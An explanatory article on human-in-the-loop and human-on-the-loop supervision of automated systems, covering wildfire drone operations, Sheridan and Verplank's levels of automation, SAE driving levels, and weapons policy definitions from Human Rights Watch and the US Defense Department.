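# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Supervision: How the Roles Are Defined and When Fixed Roles Fail

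## Approving, overriding and supervising: the basic ideas

Human in the loop and human on the loop are two roles a person can have in supervising an automatic system. A human in the loop must approve or contribute to the system's action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by default, and can stop, change or override it. The terms developed in work on aircraft, weapons and remotely operated machines. Developers now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software.

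### One operator, ten drones

*Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a NASA report on staffing small drones, illustrates the difference with an invented case. A company surveys northern California for wildfires. Each operator commands ten drones, which fly below 400 feet for about half an hour at a time. Five minutes into a flight, one drone signals that its battery is draining too fast. It has to return to base, and the other nine have to cover its area. Software proposes new paths, but the operator must review and approve them before any drone follows them. The working group that wrote the case allowed three minutes from the alert to the approval.

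This operator is in the loop. If they are looking at another screen when the alert comes, the nine working drones stay on their old routes and part of the survey area goes unwatched.

Changing only one rule puts the operator on the loop. The software now announces the new routes, waits, say, twenty seconds, and sends them to the drones unless the operator presses a stop button. The twenty seconds are the veto window, the time between a system's announcing an action and carrying it out. If the operator is looking at another screen, the new routes now take effect, whether good or bad.

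If the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval does not act, while a system that the operator only has the power to stop goes ahead. When the operator reads a plan and finds nothing wrong with it, the work may be almost the same under both arrangements. In aviation, the first is called management by consent and the second management by exception.

Commercial drone delivery already works largely with people on the loop. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a remote pilot at FlyTrex who watches up to ten delivery drones at once over Dallas. The pilot does not fly them, but once had to step in and bring a drone back safely when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. FlyTrex's competitor Wing had one operator for every sixteen drones when Scheff and colleagues wrote. They warn that such ratios depend heavily on what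 happens when a drone gets into trouble, because replanning a route takes far more of an operator's attention than watching ten drones that are flying normally.

### The loop

The loop in both phrases is a feedback loop. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a technician who regulates the temperature of an industrial oven. The technician reads the gauge, compares the reading with a target temperature and turns the heat up or down, then reads the gauge again after the oven responds. Control theorists describe such a loop as having a goal, a comparison, a control unit that decides on the correction and an effector that carries it out. Here the technician does the comparing and deciding, and so is a component of the loop. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes "human in the loop control"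 as control theory's umbrella term for such arrangements.

A thermostat can complete the control loop without a technician. If it can only suggest a setting and the technician has to turn the knob, the technician is in the loop. If it adjusts the heat itself while the technician watches the gauge, ready to use the switch, the technician is on the loop. If nobody watches, people are out of the loop.

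In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the image of the loop. They point out that in everyday speech, a colleague who is kept "in the loop" hears what is going on and normally does nothing about it, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. They add that many systems people now describe as having a human "in the loop" contain no loop at all. A program that scores loan applications, for instance, takes in data from many places and issues a decision, and nothing routinely flows back to the sources of the data. In their view, the public is then reassured by the phrase without learning what the person does.

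Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, do find a loop in such cases, but in the overseer's own work. They model that work as a cycle of monitoring a system, assessing the risks, deciding whether to act, intervening, and monitoring the effect. The cycle exists only if the overseer gets information back and can act on it, which is roughly what Wilson and colleagues doubt happens in practice. The dispute doesn't affect the definitions of the two roles, because they depend on what happens when the person does nothing. They therefore apply to a loan decision as well as to an oven.

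### Supervisory control

Much of the vocabulary of supervision comes from work on undersea vehicles at MIT in the 1970s. Divers were reaching depths where the work was too dangerous. Many undersea jobs differed each time, so fixed automation could not do them, and fully independent robots did not exist. In 1978, the engineers Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks proposed adding a modest computer to a remotely operated vehicle and keeping a person for planning and the harder decisions. They called this supervisory control. They defined it as an arrangement in which a device with sensors, motors and a computer can decide and act by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person at a distance monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or operates it directly. The drawing that accompanied this definition shows a circuit from sensor to motor that could run without anyone, extended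 to pass through a human operator. Wilson and colleagues think it may be one of the earliest drawings to show a person in such a loop.

The supervisor in this scheme has four jobs. They plan, for example by first testing a possible action on a model. They order the machine to act. They monitor what it does and adjust the computer as it goes. And they intervene by taking direct manual control.

A person and a computer can share control or trade it. They share control when both work on the same task at the same time, as when a pilot steers a drone while software holds its height. They trade control when one hands a task over to the other completely, as when software flies the whole survey and the pilot takes the drone back in a gust of wind. In sharing, the computer can lighten the operator's work or extend what the operator could do alone. In trading, it can replace the operator for a task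 or stand by as a backup in case the operator fails. Sheridan and his co-authors noted that this scheme had no quantitative theory behind it and offered it as an aid to thinking about design. Sheridan and Verplank's better-known scale of ten levels of automation, also from 1978, grew out of the same work.

The MIT laboratory was building a manipulator arm of this kind, and one of its example programs took a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the nut resists, it must still be on the thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and tries again. When the nut comes free, the arm drops it in a box. The operator writes this routine, starts it with a button and watches. To interrupt it, the operator can press a stop button, which freezes everything, or pull on the control stick, which gives the operator control of the arm at once.

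While the computer ran the arm, the operator's control stick stayed where it was, so the stick and the arm were in different positions when the operator took over. The designers had to add a transition stage to realign them before the operator could continue. An operator's understanding of a task can similarly stop matching the task, and no transition stage corrects that automatically.

### Roles, and what fixes them

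Supervisory control covers both roles. The operator of the MIT arm is in the loop when deciding whether to start the nut routine, since the arm does nothing without that order, and on the loop for the next minute while the routine runs. The drone operator approves new routes and also watches ten aircraft that keep flying unless the operator intervenes. A person's role depends on the action, so one person can hold several roles on the same shift. The test for being in the loop is whether the action can go ahead without that person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that even a signature everyone treats as a formality puts the signer in the loop if nothing can go ahead without it.

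A human in command sets the goals and limits within which a system acts, and the escalation rules for when it must request human help, but need not watch individual actions. Scheff and colleagues describe how a large drone company might use a small team this way. The team monitors the weather and closes areas to flight, and the automation then keeps every drone out of them. The work no longer grows with the number of aircraft, but somebody now has to maintain the weather system and restore it quickly after a fault.

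A fixed role is a supervisory role that designers assign in advance and that does not change during operation. It can differ from one action to another. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which studies published set-ups for AI coding agents, found a human approval step in 36 percent of them, mostly for actions that would destroy something, spend money or reach a live system. A rule such as "a person approves deletions and everything else runs" mixes the two roles, but it is still fixed because it applies both in routine operation and in emergencies.

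A stress condition is a change that takes a system outside the conditions its designers planned the roles for. The change may be in workload, available time, information, the machine's reliability or the operator's own state, such as fatigue. Gaube and colleagues' account of what supervision requires helps explain why such changes matter. To monitor well, a person has to get the right information in time, notice it and read it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill and an intervention that can still work. A flood of alerts makes the right information harder to notice, and a shorter deadline can leave even a fully competent operator unable to stop the system in time.

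Four terms from research on how people work with automation recur throughout the debate:

- *Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The three parts come from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose model dominates the field, according to *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*.
- The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the slower and poorer takeover by people who have been watching a task instead of doing it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe two difficulties that can arise when automation behaves unexpectedly: understanding the system, and getting manual control back.
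- *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.
- *Complacency* is reduced checking of automation that has been reliable so far. Researchers often add that the reduced checking must lead to a failure, as *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports. On that stricter reading an operator who stops checking and gets away with it is not complacent, which seems too generous to the operator.

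These problems can occur in either role. An operator who approves routes can accept a bad one out of automation bias, and then the approval step has taken time without catching the error. An operator on the loop is more exposed to the out-of-the-loop problem, because the role is mostly watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

### The machine-learning sense

Machine learning uses "human in the loop" in a separate sense, often for people who label training data or rate a model's answers so that the model improves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace today's usage to three lineages: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's input trains the system. These lineages can overlap, since a developer may later use a person's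 approval of an agent's action as training data. Labelling does form a real loop, as Wilson and colleagues concede, but it isn't designed for oversight, and it gives the person who labels the data no way to stop what the finished system later does. The question of fixed roles concerns supervision of a system while it acts, so the machine-learning sense is not relevant to it.

### The question and the evidence

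In the wildfire case's second emergency, a light aircraft flies through the survey area without coordinating with the drones. One operator has to hold three drones in a safe place and a neighbouring operator has to hold four, and the two must then agree on how to finish the survey. The working group estimated that this would take ten minutes, and it put the aircraft and the failing battery in separate flights.

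Suppose the battery alert arrives one minute after the aircraft does. If the operator must approve every new route and deals with the aircraft first, the new routes are delayed by nine minutes in a thirty-minute flight. The drone with the failing battery is delayed too if its route home needs approval. If the software instead acts unless the operator objects, that drone turns for home almost at once, but the operator is too busy to check whether the other drones' new routes keep clear of the aircraft. Requiring approval was a sensible choice for a single fault on a calm day, but it causes the delay when the two emergencies overlap.

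The question is whether either role, fixed in advance, still works when conditions change. Every arrangement fails sometimes, so rejecting fixed roles requires evidence that a role that can change during operation would do better under the same stress. A fixed role is at least easy to learn, whereas an operator whose role can change has to notice the change and know, in the middle of an emergency, who now decides.

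Several kinds of evidence bear on when fixed roles fail. Conceptual analysis and formal models can establish that a fixed role must fail under certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in a control room. Laboratory experiments are the most direct test available because they can change the role while keeping the task the same, but volunteers in short sessions are poor substitutes for experienced operators. Pooling many experiments can distinguish a stable effect from a chance result. Accident reports describe work under real stress, but investigators usually write them only after something has gone wrong, so they don't show how often the same role worked. Records from systems in use also cover uneventful days, but companies seldom run the same operation under two roles side by side, so it is hard to separate the effect of the role from the effects of the machine, the training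 and the weather.

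## The Sheridan and Verplank levels and the taxonomies that followed

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on work at MIT with remotely operated vehicles, lists ten levels of automation. They range from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, with eight intermediate arrangements. Two adjacent levels are those in which a person must approve an action and in which a person has a chance to stop it. Sheridan later explained in the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not.

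Later authors usually reprint the shorter wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The list below paraphrases that wording and adds to each level what happens if the person says nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
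| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| | **Approval gives way to a veto window** | |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead and the person hears nothing |
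| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead and the person may hear nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

The wildfire operator who must approve new routes is in the loop, at level 5. With the twenty-second countdown, the same operator is on the loop, at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because someone who hears about an action only afterwards cannot prevent it, but may be able to reverse it or stop the next one. The list has no level for either ability.

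The levels measure three different things, although they are numbered as a single scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers the person. Levels 5 and 6 differ in who can start the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so a machine at level 9 need not do more of the work than one at level 7.

### What the short list leaves out

Sheridan and Verplank's original scale filled three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) compares it with the shorter reprinted version and describes what was left out. For each level, the original had columns for a description of the arrangement, the person's functions and the computer's functions. The six functions were requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party about it. Arrows between the person's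 column and the computer's showed what each had to do before the other could continue. The reprinted version keeps only the descriptions, which are mainly about the computer.

Johnson and colleagues divide the six functions into task work (getting options, selecting and starting) and coordination between two parties (requesting, approving and telling). At level 1, the person does all the task work and there is nothing to coordinate. At level 5, the computer can do all the task work, leaving the person only coordination. This is a different kind of work, although the short list presents it as less of the same work.

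The original table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level applied to one decision, such as whether a drone should take a new route. Researchers later applied the levels to whole vehicles and teams, which Johnson and colleagues think goes far beyond what the table could support.

Level 6 also changed when the list was shortened. In the fuller wording that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the short list gives the person a "restricted time to veto". A three-second countdown would meet the later wording but, for most decisions, not the earlier one. Describing a system as level 6 without giving the length of the veto window therefore omits the detail that determines whether the person has enough time to use the veto.

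Johnson and colleagues also noticed that stopping is not among the six functions, although level 6 depends on it. Their redrawn diagram of level 6 has an "approve" function but no "stop" function. This looks like an oversight in the table, since the MIT laboratory's own manipulator arm had a stop button. The omission matters because people now use level 6 to explain what a human on the loop is. Without a stop function, designers have nowhere in the scheme to record how long stopping takes or what state it leaves the machine in.

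The table also implicitly assumes that the person always opens the exchange and has an implied duty to follow what happens next, because only the person can "request" options and only the computer can "tell". In the wildfire case, the drone opens the exchange by reporting a failing battery while the operator may be busy with something else. The ten levels do not distinguish between a person who has just asked for options, and is presumably paying attention, and one who receives an unexpected proposal and may not be.

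### Consent and exception in the cockpit

In 1991 Charles Billings, a human-factors researcher at NASA, drew a similar distinction based on what pilots do. He described a continuum of pilot roles from direct manual control to fully autonomous operation. Management by delegation, in which the pilot gives the autopilot a heading, altitude or path to follow, is near the middle. Management by consent and management by exception come next.

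Under management by consent, the pilots give goals to the automation, which then works by itself but must obtain their agreement before each new phase of flight or before certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. Billings saw an advantage in this, since a pilot who has to agree to each phase knows what the aircraft is about to do and has a natural moment to object. He also insisted that the consent be informed, and said that researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

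Flight management computers of the period could already fly an entire programmed route under management by exception. Billings worried that pilots would not stay involved. An alert pilot can follow such a flight closely, but pilots get tired, and on a long ocean crossing they may have very little to do for hours.

Management by consent and management by exception correspond only roughly to levels 5 and 6. Level 5 concerns a single action, but consent in Billings's sense can cover a whole phase of flight. Management by exception also doesn't require the system to announce each action and wait, as level 6 does. A pilot managing by exception may therefore have a standing power to intervene but no veto window.

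Some airliners of the time also had systems further along the continuum. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 automatically reconfigured most of its failed subsystems and then alerted the crew, which corresponds to level 7. Some propeller aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of thrust and turned the blades edge-on to the wind to cut drag. Once the pilots had armed the device, it acted without warning them first.

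### Endsley and Kaber's four functions

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber note that designers had traditionally given a task either to the person or to the machine, and that others had since proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved. Endsley and Kaber divide control into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of the ten levels in their scale assigns every function to the person, the computer or both. They tested the levels in a simulated control task.

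Four levels from the middle of the scale show how it works.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6, blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7, rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8, automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |

This is more informative than the 1978 short list, because a designer can see what the operator still does. It also shows that the order of the levels depends on which task one cares more about, generating options or selecting one. Moving from level 6 (blended decision making) to level 7 (rigid system), the person gains sole charge of selecting but no longer helps generate the options. At level 8, the person helps generate options again but no longer selects.

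Endsley and Kaber call their ninth level supervisory control, using the phrase more narrowly than Sheridan does. The computer generates options, selects one and implements it, while a human on the loop monitors and can intervene. They add that when the person intervenes and picks a different option, the arrangement in effect becomes decision support. On their account, an on-the-loop role already includes a change of role, which happens when the person is most likely to be under pressure.

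### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single level for a whole system with a separate level for each of four stages of its work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the other three.

For example, suppose that during the wildfire survey the battery is failing and a light aircraft intrudes, but the software cannot detect the aircraft, so the operator hears about it over the radio.

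| Stage | Failing battery | Light aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The drone measures its battery and sends an alert (automatic) | The operator hears a radio call (manual) |
| Analysing it | Software estimates the remaining flight time and the area left uncovered (automatic) | The operator works out which drones are in the way (manual) |
| Deciding | Software proposes routes and the operator approves them (level 5) | The operator chooses which drones to hold (level 1) |
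| Carrying it out | The drones fly the new routes themselves (automatic) | The drones hold position themselves (automatic) |

The survey system's level of automation varies with the emergency and the stage. It is highly automated for the battery emergency, except at the decision stage, and manual for the aircraft emergency until the drones receive their orders. An average of the four stages would describe neither emergency, and it would hide that the operator's approval in the battery case relied on an analysis the operator did not make.

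In this model, the two roles differ only at the decision stage. Replacing the approval with a twenty-second countdown moves that stage from level 5 to level 6 and leaves the other three unchanged. But those other stages affect how well the person can perform either role. If the software's estimate of battery life is wrong, an operator who sees only the proposed routes will probably approve a bad plan or fail to stop it.

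Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to choose levels by their consequences, primarily their effect on human performance. Other criteria include the reliability of the automation and the harm a wrong decision or action could cause. All of these can change during operation. Smoke may make a camera less reliable, and a drone's mistake is more serious when another aircraft is nearby. A level that met the model's criteria at design time can therefore fail them mid-flight. That does not necessarily mean the system should switch levels at that point, because the model doesn't account for the drawbacks of switching.

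### The driving levels

The most familiar taxonomy is the one for cars. In 2014 SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, published six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who must take over when something goes wrong. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road even while the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and the person may stop watching, but must take over when alerted. At level 4, nobody has to take over, but the car can drive itself only within a limited area or in suitable weather. Level 5 removes those limits.

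A level 2 driver is on the loop. A level 3 driver is on standby while the system drives, neither in the loop nor on it, since they approve nothing and need not watch. Their role depends on responding when the car asks them to take over. If they don't respond, the car could hand back control after a set time, to someone who may be asleep, or it could do something safer. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) derive an optimal design for this request to intervene. They prove that a level 3 car with this design no longer fits the label "conditional driving automation", and conclude that the definition is incomplete and that the scale lacks at least one important level.

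The SAE scale also leaves out a good deal of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that it excludes automatic emergency braking and similar safety systems, although these take over part of the driver's control of the car. A car that can brake hard on its own may therefore still count as level 0. Frank Flemisch, whose scale of driving assistance was a forerunner of SAE's, and his colleagues propose a further dimension that separates the driving task into layers of navigation, guidance and control. A driver can choose the route while the car steers, and a single number for the car would not show which of the two the person still does.

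### Whether the levels form an order

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels go from less to more of anything. A computer that only gets the options may have more influence over the outcome than the person who selects one, if it filters them and the person has no other way of knowing what was possible. Endsley and Kaber's rigid system has this form, as does an approval screen that shows the wildfire operator one plan and an "accept" button.

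Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings. It can mean self-sufficiency (the ability to do a job without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Johnson and colleagues apply both meanings to their level 6 machine, which is in the middle of the scale. The machine is fully autonomous in the first sense because it can do the whole task without help, but it has no autonomy in the second because it works only at a person's direction.

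How autonomous a machine is also depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough one. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's competition for driverless vehicles, had to complete a course by themselves. Some could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous at driving the course but fully autonomous at following an empty road.

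Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report by a US aviation working group on several airlines that had written a simple hierarchy of automation levels into their policies. After using it in training and operations, some concluded that automation levels do not form a linear hierarchy. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural ranking. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation.

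Jamieson and Skraaning's other example is weaker. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. One audience's response proves little, particularly as the speaker's technical group had already spent five or six meetings on the idea.

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 still holds despite this objection, because whether an action can start without the person is a yes-or-no question that doesn't depend on how the other eight levels are ranked. The objection does apply to the assumptions that the step from level 4 to level 5 is the same size as the step from level 5 to level 6, and that a higher level always leaves the person with less influence.

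### Substitution and interdependence

The levels also inherited an older assumption that engineers can give each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine, without changing the rest of the work. In 1951 a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, preparing for a national air traffic control system, drew up a list that encouraged this approach. The committee listed improvisation and judgment among the things people do better, and responding quickly and applying force smoothly among the things machines do better.

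Sidney Dekker and David Woods challenged this assumption in 2002. They argued that a machine which takes over a task does more than replace the person. It also creates new work for the person and new ways to go wrong, which the designer often fails to foresee. When software plans the drones' routes, for instance, the operator has to check the plan under a deadline, without having thought through the alternatives. Checking may be easier or harder than planning, but it is a different skill, and a level number cannot show which skill the operator needs.

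Parasuraman and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that automation changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands, and they make those effects the main test of a design. The two sides disagree about whether the level of automation can be used to predict the changes. Dekker and Woods give reasons to doubt that it can, but only experiments can settle the question.

Johnson and colleagues think the four-stage model is still incomplete because it separates the stages and barely covers how the person and the computer rely on each other within them. They redraw level 6 with two extra columns for what the person and the computer each need from the other. To approve an action, the person needs to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. To select one, the computer needs the person's preferences and any constraints on the activity. Some of this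 support, such as a warning or a progress report that the work is running late, is optional because the task can go ahead without it.

Two versions of the wildfire software could both be at level 5. One displays the new routes and an "accept" button. The other also shows the uncertainty in the battery estimate and which areas will go unwatched. Both put the operator in the loop, but an operator with the second version has a much better chance of catching a bad route. If the first version fails, the fault may lie in the display rather than the role, and a critic of fixed roles would have to rule that out. Johnson and colleagues go further and say that optional support is what separates great teams from good ones, but they base this on their own observations, not measurements.

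### High automation with high human control

The short list puts full human control at one end and full automation at the other, so more automation seems to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this trade-off is unnecessary. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, which gives four regions. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could approve its release in time. A piano has high human control and little automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman wants most designers to aim for the fourth region, where both are high, and gives the example of surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places.

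The surgeon's case conflicts with the ten levels only when people apply them to an entire job. Sheridan and Verplank first limited them to single elemental steps, in which the machine either can act without the person or cannot. Over a whole operation, the machine can gain control without leaving the person with less overall. The robot can handle the fine movements while the surgeon decides where to cut, and the surgeon may end up with more control over the result than a scalpel would have allowed.

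Shneiderman's interlocks are harder to fit into the ten levels. An aircraft's reverse thrusters will not engage until a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked while it is very hot. In both cases the machine blocks the person's action. Levels 5 to 10 all concern what the person can do about the machine's action, and none of the ten levels covers a machine blocking the person. Yet in many real systems, each can block the other. A drone's software might keep it inside its permitted area whatever the operator orders, while the operator can still block any route the software proposes.

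The critics agree on the problem but not on how to fix it. Johnson and colleagues want designers to treat machines more like team members. Shneiderman rejects this approach and says computers should support people rather than be their partners.

### Sheridan's reply

Responding to the complaint that his levels give designers poor guidance, Sheridan wrote in a 2018 piece that he and Verplank never intended them as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). In the same piece, he cited the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context. He had already expressed surprise in 2000 that people took the published descriptions so seriously.

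This is a fair defence of the 1978 list, but it does not cover the four-stage model, which Sheridan helped to write and which offers designers "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. His later view seems more modest. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubts that anyone can make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expects the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

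The list has entered official guidance. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 human-factors design standard, includes a table of automation levels in its part on allocating functions. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) explains that engineers like such tables because most of them have little training in how people work with complex systems, and the levels gave them a way to picture the possible designs and a vocabulary for arguing about them. She agrees that nobody meant the levels as rigid criteria.

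Specialists still disagree about whether to repair the levels or drop them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped to create and proposes changes to make it more useful in design. Jamieson and Skraaning would consider abandoning it, arguing that decades of refinement have not produced reliable predictions. Arguments about definitions cannot settle this dispute without experimental results.

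### What a taxonomy can prove

Definitions can still settle some questions. In the four-stage model, "human in the loop" is an incomplete description of a whole system, because a person's approval at the decision stage does not establish who gathered and analysed the information. Inagaki and Sheridan proved a published definition incomplete without testing any drivers.

A classification cannot show that fixed roles fail, or even whether twenty seconds is long enough for a veto. The ten levels don't require a designer to choose one and keep it. A system could work at level 5 in calm conditions and at level 6 in an emergency, and the table would describe both states equally well. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless say that supervisory control was static as first conceived, and that this prompted later work on systems that reallocate tasks as they run.

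The ten levels include no variable for the conditions in which a task is done. Cummings adds one, uncertainty, in the scheme she now prefers for teaching engineers. She plots it against a ranking of tasks that runs from practised skills, through rules and knowledge, to expertise. A computer may plan a poor route even though the task follows rules and so seems well suited to automation. The program can account for only the factors its designers thought to include, so it may send a vehicle along a route that an accident or bad weather has made useless. The person's contribution becomes more valuable as uncertainty rises.

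If that is right, the choice between levels 5 and 6 is harder. Rising uncertainty is a reason to require the operator's approval, because the plan is more likely to be wrong. But the same emergency may leave the operator less time to approve the plan, which is a reason to let the software act.

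## How weapons policy and law define the two roles

The difference between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto matters a great deal when the action is firing a gun or refusing a loan. Military planners, campaigners and lawmakers have all defined this distinction, often in the same words, but their definitions divide the two roles at different points.

### The Air Force's "man on the loop"

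The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) equates "man on the loop" with supervisory control, the arrangement that Sheridan and Verplank had studied in undersea vehicles. The loop is the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected computers to complete it in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047, and people to move from being in the loop to monitoring "the execution of certain decisions".

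The planners did not explain how anyone could stop a decision that takes a microsecond. They wanted commanders to set a system's level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase. They also wanted the people monitoring the system to be able to override it or change its level of autonomy instantly in mid-mission, so the on-the-loop role was not fixed. However, changing the role depended on a radio link, and the planners warned that no network can guarantee that a message gets through. A supervisor whose link is jammed cannot override the aircraft or change its level of autonomy.

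The planners left open whether a machine should ever make a lethal decision. They thought political and military leaders had to settle that first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, a colonel in charge of remotely piloted aircraft later described one pilot on the loop for a fleet of small drones that largely operate by themselves, while a person still decides on airstrikes. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the 2009 plan, but by then campaigners had adopted the phrase "on the loop".

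### Human Rights Watch's three categories

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divides robotic weapons into three kinds:

- *Human in the loop*: the robot can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
- *Human on the loop*: the robot can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
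- *Human out of the loop*: the robot can do both without any human input or interaction.

Campaigners use the term "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Whether the proposed ban covers a weapon can therefore depend on how well its supervision works, which nobody can determine from the design.

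Some existing weapons were already hard to classify. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, installed along the border with North Korea in 2010, detected people by heat and motion and needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without one. Changing modes could therefore move the same robot from one category to another. Germany's Mantis gun could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, and its operator "only has to monitor" the process. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If it did not, the operator was out of the loop despite monitoring the gun.

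### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not require a human in the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before anyone switches the weapon on, which is closer to being in command than in the loop. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. The same article objects to loop language because it implies continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack, such as artillery shells that the crew cannot call back after firing.

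The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator is watching and can stop it, the directive calls it "operator-supervised" but still classifies it as autonomous. The Pentagon therefore counts the weapons that campaigners call human-on-the-loop as autonomous weapons.

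The directive's classification of one kind of homing missile depends on assumptions about the battlefield. The operator picks a target and fires, and the missile's seeker locks on to something only later, in flight. The directive counts the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. If a fishing boat drifts into view after launch, the missile may choose between two vessels without human input, but it is still classified as semi-autonomous.

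The directive does provide for some changes in conditions. A weapon must be able to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. This amounts to a change of role mid-operation. It works only if the weapon can detect that it has left those limits and can reach the operator when it needs input.

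Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, and if they fire at objects such as rockets, not at people. The on-the-loop role therefore gets lighter scrutiny in the situations where the operator has the least time. There is a sensible reason for this, since nobody can deliberate over an incoming rocket and the target is not a person. But the exemption depends on the weapon's purpose and does not require evidence that the operator can use the override.

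### Definitions under revision

The 2023 wording may no longer be current. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which also calls for the definition to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks an update is enough. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

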